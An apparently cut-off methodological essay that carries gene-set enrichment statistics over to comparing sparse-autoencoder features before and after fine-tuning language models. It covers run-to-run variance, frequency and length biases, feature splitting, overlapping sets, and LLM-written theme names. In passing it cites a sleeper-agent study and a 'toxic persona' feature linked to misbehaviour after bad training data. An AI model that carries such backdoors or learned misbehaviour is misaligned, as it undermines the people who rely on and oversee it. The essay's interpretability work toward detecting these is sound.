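Suppose that a set's change varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 and between prompts with one of 2 (both invented).

| Runs | Prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.11 |
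| 5 | 10,000 | 0.09 |

Four more training runs halve the error in estimating the recipe's effect, while a hundred times as many prompts barely reduce it. An analyst with one run who resamples only prompts would get a standard error of 0.06 with 1,000 prompts and 0.006 with 100,000. A change of 0.3 would then appear to be 5 standard errors with the smaller set and 47 with the larger. As evidence about the recipe, it is only about 1.5 standard errors in both cases.

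A bootstrap, which draws new samples with replacement from the data at hand, can resample training runs and prompts together. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) proposes such a procedure, the Multi-Bootstrap, for comparing versions of the early language model BERT. It accounts for chance in the original training, the fine-tuning and the choice of test examples.

The correlation CAMERA uses may also differ depending on whether the samples are prompts or training runs. Bioconductor's *Gene set testing and correlations* explains that the correlation between two genes' test statistics is about the same as the correlation between the genes across samples. A feature for legal disclaimers and one for cooking tips may rarely fire on the same prompt, yet both may be more active in every run that produces a more verbose model. An analyst who estimates the correlation from prompts would miss this correlation across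 runs.

### Retraining the dictionary

Training the dictionary also adds variation. Paulo and Belrose trained dictionaries of about 33,000 features on Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same data in the same order but different seeds. Two of these dictionaries shared 42% of their features, more than the 30% for the larger Llama dictionary. Across nine dictionaries, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Some of these features had clear labels that predicted well when the feature would fire, so a good label doesn't show that a feature would appear again with another seed.

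The average reappearance rate of 75% that Gerasimov and colleagues found for GPT-2 is higher partly because their test is easier. They require only that two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, while Paulo and Belrose require the same of the encoder directions and the same partner in both comparisons. Gerasimov and colleagues also compared types of dictionary, each with 16,384 features:

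| Type | Features active per token | Variance explained | Reappear in at least 95% of runs | Reappear in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The L1 dictionary is the most reproducible, but in crosscoders the L1 penalty made shared concepts look exclusive to one model. A method can repeat the same error every time, so reproducible features may still be inaccurate.

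Longer training helps only up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setup, the share of features that almost never reappear leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared Gemma 2 2B dictionaries trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. The share of features that matched closely was 2% after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although training on less data gave nearly the same reconstruction quality. An analyst therefore can't infer from good reconstruction that the features would reappear in another training run.

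Unstable features also matter less to the model. They fire less than half as often as stable ones, and even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them to compensate, reconstruction and next-token predictions worsened less than when stable features were removed. But a set score that weights all features equally counts unstable features as much as stable ones. An analyst can reduce their influence by pooling features from several dictionaries and building a new one from those that recur most. After brief further training, such dictionaries explained almost as much variance as ordinary ones. An analyst with only one dictionary can get a hint from the labels, because GPT-5 guessed from a label alone whether a feature was stable, with an accuracy of 0.88.

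### A design with ten runs

A study that covers all these sources of variation is feasible for a small model. This design requires training ten models, while Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 for their comparison.

| Part of the study | Number | Source of variation it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes with the behavior, each with its own seed | 5 | Chance in training |
| Control fine-tunes, each with its own seed | 5 | Chance in training, and changes that any similar fine-tuning causes |
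| Prompts, the same for every model | 1,000 | Choice of prompts |
| Dictionaries trained on the base model with different seeds | 3 | Choice of dictionary |

The ten models process 10,000 prompts in total, and the researchers can pass the saved activations through all three dictionaries. They build the feature sets by the same procedure in each dictionary, then average each set's score over prompts and dictionaries within each run, which leaves ten numbers per set. The extra dictionaries make each number more reliable, but the sample size is still ten runs. The researchers should also report the results for each dictionary separately, because a set that stands out in only one of them is suspect.

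Each set's score is the difference between the five runs that have the behavior and the five controls, divided by the set's variation between runs. There are 252 ways to label five of the ten runs as having the behavior. For each labeling, the researchers record the largest score among all the sets, as Mootha and colleagues did in the diabetes study, so the p-value for the highest-scoring set accounts for the number of sets. If both rises and falls count, the smallest possible p-value is 2 in 252, or 0.008. It would be 0.029 with four runs in each group and 0.10 with three, so three are too few for this test.

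Five runs on each side is a minimum. *Evaluating the comparative performance of popular gene set test methods* (2019) simulated 8,700 datasets and found that, with realistic data and two to four samples, methods generally either missed real changes or produced too many false discoveries. Even for a single set chosen in advance, five runs on each side give an 80% chance of detection only if the true difference is about twice the standard deviation between runs. A team with more compute should use it for more runs before adding prompts or dictionaries.

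### When there is only one run

Nobody is likely to train a large commercial model ten times to test its features. Having only one training run matters less in an audit than having only one patient would in medicine, because biologists study patients to learn about other patients, while an auditor may care only about the model that a company is about to release. Resampling prompts is appropriate for that purpose and gives a confidence interval for the change. The analyst can then say that this model's features for financial risk are more active than the base model's on questions about money, but not that training on reckless advice makes them more active.

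An analyst who has only a list of feature differences and can't estimate their correlations can reasonably try several assumed values. *Dietary Responses in the Diabetic Brain* did this for gene sets, running a pre-ranked version of CAMERA with correlations of 0.01 and 0.05. For 100 features with a pooled score of 3, these values give corrected scores of 2.1 and 1.2, and a correlation of 0.1 gives 0.9. A finding that holds only at a correlation of 0.01 is weak. This check allows for features that move together, but if the standard errors behind the score come from the prompts of one model, it still leaves out variation between training runs.

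A developer with only one model that has the behavior can train several controls to estimate how much a set's score varies between runs of ordinary training. Ranking the model's score among the controls' scores requires few assumptions but many runs. Even if the model scores higher than every control on a set chosen in advance, p is 1/6 with five controls, and reaching 0.05 takes 19. With fewer controls, the developer can still reject some apparent findings, because a change within the range of the controls is not evidence of anything specific to the behavior.

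## Biases that bring up the same themes every time

Repeating a study doesn't reveal an error that every repetition shares. If features about code are easier to detect than others, they may top the list in all five of five fine-tunes, and the agreement will look like confirmation. Biologists have traced several errors of this kind in gene set analysis. Most have a likely counterpart among language model features, but researchers have demonstrated only some of these counterparts.

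### Frequent features are easier to detect

RNA sequencing measures a gene's expression by counting the short RNA fragments that match it. A long gene yields more fragments than a short one with the same expression, and larger counts have less chance variation relative to their size. The same proportional change is therefore more likely to be statistically significant in a long gene. Young, Wakefield and colleagues (2010) explain in *Gene ontology analysis for RNA-seq* that dividing each count by the gene's length makes the numbers comparable but doesn't remove this bias, because a number based on ten fragments is still less reliable than one based on a thousand.

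The same holds for counts of how often a feature fires. If a feature fires $n_{\text{base}}$ times in the base model and $n_{\text{ft}}$ times in the fine-tuned model on the same text, and the firings are independent, the difference in standard errors is about

$$z=\frac{n_{\text{ft}}-n_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{n_{\text{ft}}+n_{\text{base}}}}$$

Suppose fine-tuning makes two features fire 20% more often on a text of 100,000 tokens. A feature that fired on 1% of tokens goes from 1,000 to 1,200 firings, so $z$ is 4.3. A feature that fired on 0.01% goes from 10 to 12, so $z$ is 0.4. Only the first will appear in a list of significant changes.

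Ranking by ratio reverses the bias, favoring features that rarely fire. If a feature is expected to fire ten times in each model, chance produces an increase of 50% or more about one time in five. This almost never happens to a feature that fires a thousand times. Young and colleagues saw a similar reversal in genes, where a fold-change cut-off could favor short genes.

Some sets contain mostly long genes and others mostly short ones, so the length bias carries over to the sets. Young and colleagues showed this in prostate cancer cells with and without added male hormones. When they corrected for length, 8 of the 25 most significant Gene Ontology categories dropped out of the top 25. The category "membrane" fell from 16th place to 702nd. A category of unusually short genes, involved in one step of building proteins, rose from 92nd to 8th.

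GOseq first fits a smooth curve to the share of genes that changed at each length. It then draws random lists of genes, using the curve to set each gene's probability of being drawn, and counts how many members of the set each list contains. A faster version uses the Wallenius distribution, which describes drawing balls from an urn when red balls are more likely to be drawn than the others.

The method transfers directly to features, with firing frequency in place of length. Suppose 1,000 of 12,000 features changed, and the numbers (all invented) break down as follows:

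| Features | In the dictionary | Changed | In the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 3,000 | 600 (20%) | 80 |
| Rare | 9,000 | 400 (4.4%) | 20 |

If 17 of the set's 100 features changed, the ordinary test compares this with an expected 8.3 and gives a p-value of about 0.004. But 80 frequent features and 20 rare ones should include $80\times0.2+20\times0.044\approx17$ changed features whatever their subject, so the set's count is typical of random lists matched on frequency.

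Mi, Di and colleagues (2012), in *Length Bias Correction in Gene Ontology Enrichment Analysis Using Logistic Regression*, correct for length by adding it to a regression model. A version for features would be

$$\log\frac{P(\text{changed})}{1-P(\text{changed})}=a+b\cdot[\text{in the set}]+c\cdot\log(\text{frequency})$$

The analyst then tests whether $b$ is above zero. With regression, the analyst doesn't have to sort features into frequency bands, but must assume the relationship has the stated shape.

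To test whether GOseq's correction made the results more accurate, Young and colleagues compared liver and kidney samples that had been measured with both sequencing and an older chip technology that has no length bias. The corrected categories agreed better with the chip's, although the evidence for an improvement was modest (p = 0.067). Length bias may also be a smaller problem today, since *Functional Enrichment Analysis of Regulatory Elements* reports that newer ways of counting reads reduce it.

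Features have no length, however, so how often they fire is more like a gene's total number of reads, which also depends on how active the gene is. Correcting for total reads changed more than half of the significant categories in the prostate data, and only one category stayed in the top ten. Young and colleagues leave the choice between the two corrections to the researcher, because a gene's activity can be part of the biology being studied. An analyst of features should likewise report results with and without the correction. The matching should use each feature's total firings across both models, because features chosen for a low count in just the base model will tend to fire more often in the fine-tuned model by chance.

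No one appears to have measured how strongly frequency affects set tests on language models. The closest evidence is that exclusive features fire at a high rate in the crosscoders of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, but this may have a different cause.

### Longer answers contain more of everything

If an analyst counts the share of answers in which a feature appears, a model that writes longer answers will seem to have changed in many ways at once. For a feature that fires on a share $p$ of tokens, independently from one token to the next, the probability of appearing at least once in an answer of $L$ tokens is

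$$1-(1-p)^L$$

The table applies this to answers of 68 and 496 tokens, lengths that researchers have measured in real models' answers. The feature's rate per token is the same in both columns.

| Share of tokens on which the feature fires | Appears in 68-token answers | Appears in 496-token answers | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 5% | 4 |
| 0.2% | 13% | 63% | 50 |
| 0.5% | 29% | 92% | 63 |
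| 2% | 75% | 100% | 25 |
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

When answers get longer, the share of answers containing a feature rises most for features that fire about once in 200 tokens, because very rare features are still absent from most answers and very common ones were already in nearly all of them. A set of mid-frequency features can therefore look strongly enriched when only answer length has changed. This follows from arithmetic and doesn't need to be demonstrated on a model, but the calculated increases are too high for features that fire in bursts.

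Using the rate per token removes this effect but introduces a smaller one. If every answer opens with the same one-token greeting, the greeting's rate falls from 1.5% of tokens to 0.2% as answers lengthen, although the model greets users as often as before. Cutting every answer to its first 68 tokens discards the later parts, where a model may put warnings or conclusions. It is safest to compute both the share of answers and the rate per token. A set that rises on both measures has probably changed by more than length alone would explain. The increase in length is also a real change, but the analyst should report it once, as a change in length, rather than as a dozen themes.

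### One change counted many times

DNA methylation is a chemical mark on DNA that can switch off a nearby gene. Laboratories usually measure it with chips whose probes each test one site. Maksimovic, Oshlack and Phipson (2021), in *Gene set enrichment analysis for genome-wide DNA methylation data*, found that one common chip has from 1 to 1,485 probes per gene, with a median of 20. Many researchers count a gene as changed if at least one of its sites changed, so the formula for answer length applies here too. If 1% of sites changed at random, a gene with one probe would have a 1% chance of counting as changed, a gene with 20 probes would have an 18% chance, and a gene with 1,485 would be almost certain to count.

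Geeleher, Hartnett and colleagues (2013), in *Gene-set analysis is severely biased when applied to genome-wide methylation data*, showed this bias in studies of lung cancer and ulcerative colitis. Several of the gene sets that seemed enriched would also have seemed enriched in randomized data.

Maksimovic and colleagues identified a related problem, in which one probe counts for several genes because the genes overlap on the chromosome. In the most extreme case, one probe belongs to 22 genes, all in the same Gene Ontology category of 129 genes, so a change at this one site would add 22 genes to the category's overlap with the list. They also tested a list of all the sites that belong to two or more genes. This list has nothing to do with any disease, yet 114 categories were significant even after a strict correction for multiple tests.

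Their remedy is a fractional count, in which a site shared by two genes adds half a point to each and no gene can add more than one point in total. They combine this with a GOseq-style correction for the number of probes. To check the method, they drew 100 random lists of sites at each of six lengths, from 50 to 10,000. The ordinary test found too many significant categories, especially for lists of more than 500 sites. Correcting for probe numbers removed most of the excess, and the fractional count reduced it further.

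The counterpart among features is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one concept among several narrower features. Leask and colleagues demonstrated splitting directly. Its effect on an enrichment test is inferred, but the calculation is simple.

Suppose again that 1,000 of 12,000 features changed. A set has 60 features, ten of which are narrow versions of one concept, such as error messages in ten programming languages. Fine-tuning changes that concept, so all ten features change. Four of the other 50 also change, which is about what we would expect by chance. The set then has 14 changed features where we would expect 5, and the p-value is about 0.0003. If the ten features count as one, there are 5 changed units where we would expect 4.2, and the p-value is about 0.41. The concept did change, but the first calculation makes it look as if the whole set changed.

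A further complication is absorption, in which a more specific feature silences a general one. Sparse training encourages this. Suppose a token involves both a general concept, bridges, and a specific one, the Golden Gate Bridge, and that each has a direction of length 1 at right angles to the other. Using two features with activity 1 adds $2\lambda$ to the sparsity penalty. If the specific feature's direction becomes the sum of the two, that feature can reconstruct the token alone and adds only $\sqrt2\,\lambda\approx1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favors a general bridge feature that stays silent on the Golden Gate Bridge.

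The following effects of absorption on feature differences are again inferences. If fine-tuning makes the model represent bridges more strongly everywhere, part of the increase will show up in features labeled as specific landmarks. If fine-tuning instead weakens the Golden Gate feature, the general bridge feature may start to fire on tokens where it didn't before. It would then look as if the model represented bridges more strongly.

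To count a split family once, the analyst first has to find it. One way is to match each feature to its nearest neighbor in a smaller dictionary for the same model and treat features with the same match as a family. The family's score can then be the average difference of its members. *ebGSEA*, a method for methylation data, similarly scores a gene on all its sites together. The ebGSEA paper argues that corrections designed for gene length are misleading for methylation data, because a longer gene's expression is measured more reliably, whereas extra probes do not make any single site's measurement more reliable. Features can have both problems. Frequency affects how reliably we measure one feature, and splitting affects how many chances a concept has to make the list, so correcting for one does not correct for the other.

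Merging can also hide changes. If one feature for investment banks and another for river banks both match "bank" in the smaller dictionary, averaging them would obscure a change that affected only investment banks. The family count works best as a second calculation beside the ordinary one. Large families also make sets bigger, and Mubeen and colleagues report that over-representation analysis tends to give larger gene sets lower p-values.

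### Features that belong everywhere, or change every time

Some genes take part in many processes. According to a study cited in *Gene Set Analysis*, multifunctional genes make up about 26% of annotated human genes. Gillis and Pavlidis (2011), in *The Impact of Multifunctional Genes on "Guilt by Association" Analysis*, score the multifunctionality of a gene $g$ by adding up its memberships, with more weight for smaller sets:

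$$M(g)=\sum_{i:\,g\in S_i}\frac{1}{m_i\,(N-m_i)}$$

Here $m_i$ is the number of genes in set $S_i$, and $N$ is the total number of genes. When this one ranking was used to predict the members of 10,127 Gene Ontology sets, a random member of a set ranked above a random non-member with an average probability of 0.90, where guessing would give 0.5. So one fixed list of genes seems to predict nearly every function without data from any experiment.

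Gillis and Pavlidis point out that the 0.90 is circular, because they built the ranking from the same sets. In their more telling test, on real data, a standard algorithm that predicts a gene's functions from the proteins it interacts with scored 0.70. Ranking genes only by how many partners they had scored 0.63. The two methods did well on almost exactly the same sets, with a correlation of 0.95. Such predictions are "true, but not very helpful", according to Pavlidis, Gillis and colleagues (2012) in *Progress and challenges in the computational prediction of gene function using networks*.

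In an enrichment test, each multifunctional gene on the list adds one to the overlap of every set it belongs to. *Using predictive specificity to determine when gene set analysis is biologically meaningful* (Ballouz, Pavlidis and Gillis, 2016) found that heavily annotated genes are likely to appear in the results of genomic studies, where they produce enrichments that are unspecific and "highly fragile". A p-value can depend on one gene or feature. If 1,000 of 12,000 features changed, a set of 20 with five changed members has a p-value of 0.02. Without one of those five, the p-value is 0.07. If that feature belongs to 30 sets, several of them may be significant only because of it.

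ErmineJ, an enrichment program from the same research group, reports how closely a user's list follows the multifunctionality ranking. According to its help page, even a very weak correlation can have strong effects. The page advises against simply deleting multifunctional genes, because no clear line separates them from other genes and many are important.

A gene can also recur because it responds to almost anything. Crow, Lim and colleagues (2019) point out in *Predictability of human differential gene expression* that researchers rarely check whether their results are specific to the condition they study. They used 635 earlier comparisons to estimate how likely each gene is to change regardless of the experiment. According to *Differential Expression Enrichment Tool (DEET)*, genes related to sex, inflammation, cellular responses and the material between cells changed often, while genes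 for basic cell maintenance rarely did.

*Differential and spatial expression meta-analysis of genes identified in genome-wide association studies* applies these estimates to 12 top candidate genes for depression, 11 of which had an estimate. Nine scored above 0.73, so their changes may reflect processes common to many diseases. The other two scored 0.37 and 0.18, which makes them better candidates for something specific to depression. *Large-scale analysis of temporal gene expression variation in peripheral blood* uses the same estimates to investigate a possible cause, testing whether genes whose expression fluctuates within one person over time are over-represented among those that studies keep reporting.

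It is reasonable to infer that some features change in most fine-tunes of language models, and there is some evidence for this. Chopra's code features are weak evidence, since such features may just be common in the dictionary. The sleeper-agent study is stronger evidence, because the apparent enrichment was even higher in the control.

The field lacks a table like Crow's. A laboratory could fine-tune one base model on, say, 30 harmless datasets and publish how often each feature appeared among the changed features. Others could reuse the table for any comparison that uses the same base model, dictionary and measure of change. The datasets would need to differ in subject and format, because 30 sets of customer-service chats would mainly identify features that change when a model learns customer service.

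Such a table should be shown beside the results, not used to filter them. OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature helped explain why several kinds of bad training data produced similar misbehavior. If the collection had included those kinds of data, the feature would have looked generic, and a filter would have removed the most important entry on the list.

### Better-known genes and better-known concepts

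Some genes appear in many sets because they do many things, and others because more people have studied them. Gillis and Pavlidis leave open which explains their ranking. Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology*, measured how uneven the annotation is. Excluding annotations that software had assigned without review, 16% of human protein-coding genes had 58% of the annotations in 2015, and a third of the genes had none. Tomczak and colleagues attribute this partly to a feedback loop in which researchers run an enrichment analysis, choose well-annotated genes for further study and publish results that add more annotations to the same genes.

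To find out how much this matters, they took lists of changed genes from 104 disease analyses and tested them against each year's version of the Gene Ontology. The lists stayed the same, so any difference in the results came from the change in version. They measured agreement between two versions as the number of terms significant in both divided by the number significant in either. When they kept the 2015 term structure and varied only the annotations, results from pre-2011 annotations had a median agreement of at most 0.1 with the 2015 results.

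Tomczak and colleagues' clearest example is influenza. Biologists had known since 1981 that infected people produce interferon-gamma, an immune signal, but the Gene Ontology had no term for the response to it until 2008. By 2011 only 15 genes were labeled with the term, and two of those were on the influenza list of 967 genes. By 2012 the number of labeled genes had grown to 87, and the term became significant. Tomczak and colleagues link the growth to the 2009 flu pandemic, after which the yearly number of influenza papers roughly doubled. An analyst who ran the test in 2010 would have missed a well-known part of the immune response.

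The likely counterpart is that language models write better labels for familiar concepts. This is an inference, because published tests of labels don't report results by how familiar the concept is. The default label for the feature about Dart, a less common programming language, fits this pattern because it is too broad. If this happens often, sets for familiar subjects will include features that don't belong, and sets for unfamiliar subjects will be too small to reach significance. A summary would then describe most changes in terms of familiar subjects.

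Labels also change as the models that write them improve. GPT-5's labels and Neuronpedia's default labels would produce different sets even if the feature differences were the same. An analyst can measure the effect of labeling by having a second model relabel the features, rebuilding the sets and repeating the test. Reports should name the labeling model and its version, as biologists should name the version of the Gene Ontology. Testing a sample of labels from each set on newly written text would show whether some subjects have worse labels than others.

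### How often would this theme appear anyway?

Each correction deals with one known bias, and an analysis may have other, unknown ones. A more general check is to run the whole procedure, including labeling and naming, on lists that cannot reflect the behavior of interest. Random lists of background features, which should match the real list in length and feature frequency, show which themes the sets and labels produce without fine-tuning. Lists from control fine-tunes also include features that change with any training.

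Suppose an analyst compares a model trained on reckless financial advice with 1,000 random lists and ten controls, and gets these invented results:

| Theme | $p$ in the model under study | Also significant in random lists | Also significant in controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code formatting | 0.0001 | 31% | 9 of 10 |
| Polite closings | 0.0005 | 4% | 8 of 10 |
| Financial risk | 0.002 | 4% | 0 of 10 |

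Code formatting has the smallest p-value but is the least informative theme. It comes up in nearly a third of random lists, while a test at the 5% level should find it in about one in 20, so something is wrong with the set. It may contain a large family of split features. Polite closings pass the random check but appear in most controls, so the change is probably real and has little to do with financial advice. The change would still be worth reporting if it were much larger than in any control. Financial risk has the largest p-value and is the only theme that seems specific to this model.

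Ten controls allow only a rough estimate. A theme that appears in none of them could still appear in up to 26% of similar fine-tunes, at 95% confidence, and lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 controls. Random lists take almost no resources by comparison, so the analyst has little reason to leave them out. The analyst also has to decide beforehand when two themes count as the same, because a language model may label one list "polite closings" and the next "customer-service tone". Whoever makes that judgment should not know which list came from the model under study.

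## Merging overlapping sets and naming themes

An analysis with the right background, null hypothesis and controls can still return too many results to read. In *Enrichment Map*, Merico, Isserlin and colleagues (2010) compared breast cancer cells with and without 24 hours of estrogen treatment. Of 2,378 Gene Ontology sets, 156 were significant, even with strict thresholds (p < 0.001 and a false discovery rate below 5%). Several concerned microtubules, which form part of the cell's internal skeleton, but these sets were far apart in the results table, so a reader could easily miss that they were related.

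Such lists are long mainly because sets overlap and some contain others. Narrow Gene Ontology terms sit inside broader ones, so one changed pathway can make a whole chain of sets significant. The same thing happens with feature sets if a feature can belong to both "financial risk" and "money".

### Four significant sets, perhaps two changes

Suppose again that 1,000 of 12,000 features changed, and that four sets are significant (the numbers are invented).

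| Set | Features | Changed | Expected | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 200 | 27 | 16.7 | 0.008 |
| Financial risk | 60 | 15 | 5.0 | 0.00009 |
| Investment advice | 50 | 12 | 4.2 | 0.0007 |
| Legal disclaimers | 40 | 9 | 3.3 | 0.005 |

The Money set contains every feature in the Financial risk and Investment advice sets. Those two sets share 40 features, 11 of which changed. The Legal disclaimers set shares no features with the others.

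Alexa, Rahnenführer and Lengauer (2006), in *Improved scoring of functional groups from gene expression data*, proposed two ways to account for nested sets, called "elim" and "weight" in their software topGO. Elim tests the narrowest sets first. When a set is significant, the software removes its genes from every broader set that contains it before testing those broader sets. In the example, Money would keep 130 features, 11 of them changed, which is about as many as expected by chance (p ≈ 0.5), so Money drops off the list. Financial risk and Investment advice both stay, because neither contains the other.

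*Gene set enrichment analysis with topGO* (Alexa and Rahnenführer, 2008) gives a real example that compares two kinds of leukemia. The set "regulation of T cell activation" has 19 genes, 12 of which changed, and an ordinary test gives $p=1.3\times10^{-7}$. A narrower set inside it, "positive regulation of T cell activation", has 15 genes, 9 of which changed. Removing those 15 leaves the broader set with four genes, and its p-value rises to 0.005. But three of the four changed, which is a larger share than in the narrower set. The change seems to extend beyond positive regulation, and the p-value is weaker only because few genes are left.

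Elimination therefore discards evidence that a change is broad. If fine-tuning makes a model agree with its users on every subject, elimination may leave agreement about politics, poetry and diets as separate findings and drop the general set that describes the change best. Reporting how many of the general set's remaining members changed would reveal this. The count is 3 of 4 in the leukemia data and 11 of 130 for Money.

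The weighting method reduces a gene's weight in the less significant of two related sets instead of removing the gene. It therefore favors the most significant set in each neighborhood, which need not be the narrowest, according to *Genome-wide patterns of local adaptation in Western European Drosophila melanogaster natural populations*. In the leukemia data, the narrower set kept its original p-value of 0.00001 under weighting, whereas elimination raised it to 0.002. Under both methods, the result for one set depends on the results for related sets, so the usual corrections for multiple testing no longer apply. *Neutrophil degranulation, NETosis and platelet degranulation pathway genes are co-induced* uses a strict cut-off of p < 0.0005 instead, noting that topGO recommends against such a correction.

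Enrichment Map, the program by Merico and colleagues, keeps every significant set and shows how the sets overlap. It draws each one as a point and links pairs that share enough members, using one of two measures:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},\qquad O(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{\min(|A|,|B|)}$$

For Financial risk and Investment advice, the Jaccard index $J$ is 40/70, or 0.57, and the overlap coefficient $O$ is 0.8. For Financial risk and Money, $J$ is only 0.3, but $O$ is 1 because one set contains the other. With a cut-off of 0.5, both measures link Financial risk to Investment advice, but only the overlap coefficient adds Money to the group. Neither measure links Legal disclaimers to any of the three.

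In the estrogen data, most of the significant sets fell into groups about making proteins, processing RNA and dividing cells, which fits estrogen's known role in making cells multiply. The researchers circled and named these groups by hand, and removed a few very general sets, such as "protein complex assembly", to tidy the map. An analyst who removes general sets should list them, because a broad change might appear only in them.

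A third approach prunes the list by meaning. REVIGO, introduced by Supek, Bošnjak and colleagues (2011) in *REVIGO Summarizes and Visualizes Long Lists of Gene Ontology Terms*, clusters similar terms and keeps one representative of each cluster. Users can let the p-values guide the choice, as *Biological Processes Underlying Genetic Adaptation of Larches* did. Financial risk would then be kept to represent both itself and Investment advice. But REVIGO measures similarity using the ontology and a general protein database, not the genes that changed in the experiment. Two similar terms can be significant because of different genes, in which case pruning one discards a separate finding.

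Condensed collections merge overlapping sets before the experiment. The Hallmark collection in MSigDB reduces thousands of overlapping gene sets to 50, and GO Slims are cut-down versions of the Gene Ontology. Fewer sets mean fewer tests and a shorter list of results. However, *rrvgo*, which presents another pruning tool, warns that a slimmed ontology may hide findings about the specific terms it leaves out. A condensed collection for language models might well include a set for finance but none for reckless financial advice.

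None of these methods gives a merged group its own p-value, and testing the pooled members on the same data would be circular. The analyst can instead report the original p-values beside the group's name.

### Language models that name gene sets

Merico and colleagues named their themes by hand, but a language model can suggest a name in seconds. Biologists have measured how good the suggested names are by comparing them with the accepted names that many gene sets already have.

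Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, gave five models the genes from Gene Ontology terms. They asked each model for a short name, a supporting essay and a confidence score from 0 to 1. A model was supposed to answer "system of unrelated proteins" if its confidence score was 0.

They then compared GPT-4's names for 1,000 gene sets with the official ones. A name counted as a close match if it was more similar in meaning to the official name than 95% of all the names in the ontology were. GPT-4's names were close matches for 60% of the sets, compared with about 5% expected for random names. For another 13%, its name matched a broader concept. The paper's headline figure of 73% combines these two groups. For the other 27%, GPT-4's name was wrong or at least different. Even a close match can miss what is specific about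 a set. For example, "DNA damage response and repair" counted as a match for "response to X-ray".

The test on random genes is the most useful for our purposes. GPT-4 gave zero confidence to 87% of random sets, so it still named 13%. The other four models were confident about random sets more often, and Llama 2's confidence did not fall significantly. Ordinary enrichment analysis found at least one significant term for 27% of the random sets. A well-calibrated correction should allow this for only about 5%, so the enrichment software may have had a fault, such as undercounting tests, which Ziemann and colleagues found in some tools.

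Hu and colleagues also tested lists in which half the genes came from a real set and half were random. Enrichment analysis nearly always found significant terms for these lists. Those results are correct, because a list in which half the genes share a function is enriched for that function. Hu and colleagues call enrichment analysis less conservative than GPT-4 because of these results, but a low confidence score from GPT-4 is useful for a different purpose, as a sign that one name will not cover the whole list.

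GPT-4 proposed names for 135 of 300 gene clusters from experiments, while enrichment analysis found significant terms for 229. Many of the enriched terms were poor summaries. For one cluster of 16 proteins, the most significant term was "negative regulation of pancreatic juice secretion", because the cluster contained three of the five genes with that label. GPT-4 named the same cluster "regulation of cullin–RING ubiquitin ligase (CRL) complexes", which are part of the cell's system for breaking down proteins. Hu and colleagues report that GPT-4's essay connected all 16 proteins to these complexes. But the essay describes four of the proteins as not directly interacting with them, so a count of the members that support a name can be too high.

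Four scientists checked 403 sentences from GPT-4's essays and could verify 88%. Of the rest, 15 sentences put a gene in the wrong category and 34 were speculation. A separate GPT-4 system added 489 citations, and for 22% of them the cited paper's title and abstract did not support the sentence.

### Checking the names against databases

*GeneAgent* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adds a fact-checking step to the same approach. GPT-4 writes a name and an essay, splits them into claims, and looks up the genes in 18 biological databases. The system marks each claim as supported, partly supported or refuted, then revises the name and essay. To keep the test fair, the researchers blocked databases that contained the answers.

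Across 1,106 gene sets, GeneAgent checked almost 16,000 claims and found support for 84%. It refuted 8%, marked 1% as partly supported and reached no clear decision on most of the others. Human reviewers examined 132 decisions and judged 92% correct. The names improved modestly, with 76.9% closer to the accepted name than to at least 90% of the alternatives, compared with 74.5% for GPT-4 alone. GeneAgent sometimes rejected a correct name because the databases lacked the evidence, and sometimes approved a wrong one after consulting an unsuitable database. All 1,106 sets have a known name, so this benchmark doesn't measure how often GeneAgent would name a random set.

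A model can also name a real pathway that doesn't fit the genes. *PathGround* (Ye, 2026) asked GPT-4.1 for three to five pathways for each of 229 synthetic gene sets. About 97% of the answers named a pathway that exists in KEGG or Reactome, another pathway database. Only 71% had enough support among the genes, which usually meant that the set included at least three members of the pathway and that the overlap was larger than chance would explain. Of pathways drawn at random from the databases, 5% had enough support.

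In one case, the list contained 15 genes for a stage of energy metabolism and a few for immune signaling. GPT-4.1 named "Interferon Signaling", although only two of the genes belong to that pathway. Most unsupported answers were familiar pathways like this one, and GPT-4.1's explanations for them were as cautious as the rest, so a reader could not have identified these answers from the tone.

Ye's 71% rises to 85% if the support rule requires only two shared genes and falls to 50% if it requires five. Asking for at least three pathways may also have encouraged weak answers, because 162 of the 229 sets came from a single pathway. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so current models may do better.

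The order of the genes also affected GPT-4.1's answers. When Ye shuffled the genes in 60 of the lists, the model returned the same set of pathways only 27% of the time, even at temperature zero, which should make answers nearly repeatable. The average Jaccard index between the old and new answers was 0.68, the same as after deleting a fifth of the genes.

Other successors change how the language model is used. *Gene-R1* (2025) trains a small model to reason step by step toward a name, but scores each name by its similarity to the accepted one. This score doesn't measure whether the listed genes support the name. *Knowledge-guided Contextual Gene Set Analysis Using Large Language Models* (2025) runs an enrichment analysis first, then has a language model filter and summarize the significant pathways. This order is safer because the model can choose only among pathways that have passed a test.

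Names for groups of features are harder to check than names for gene sets, because databases record what genes do, whereas a feature usually has only a label written by another language model. Two of these checks still work without a database. The analyst can give the naming model the random lists used to find recurring themes and count how often it returns no name, and can shuffle the real list to see whether the name changes. The analyst can also ask the model which features support the name, and have someone check those features against the texts that activate them.

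### Meta-Autointerp

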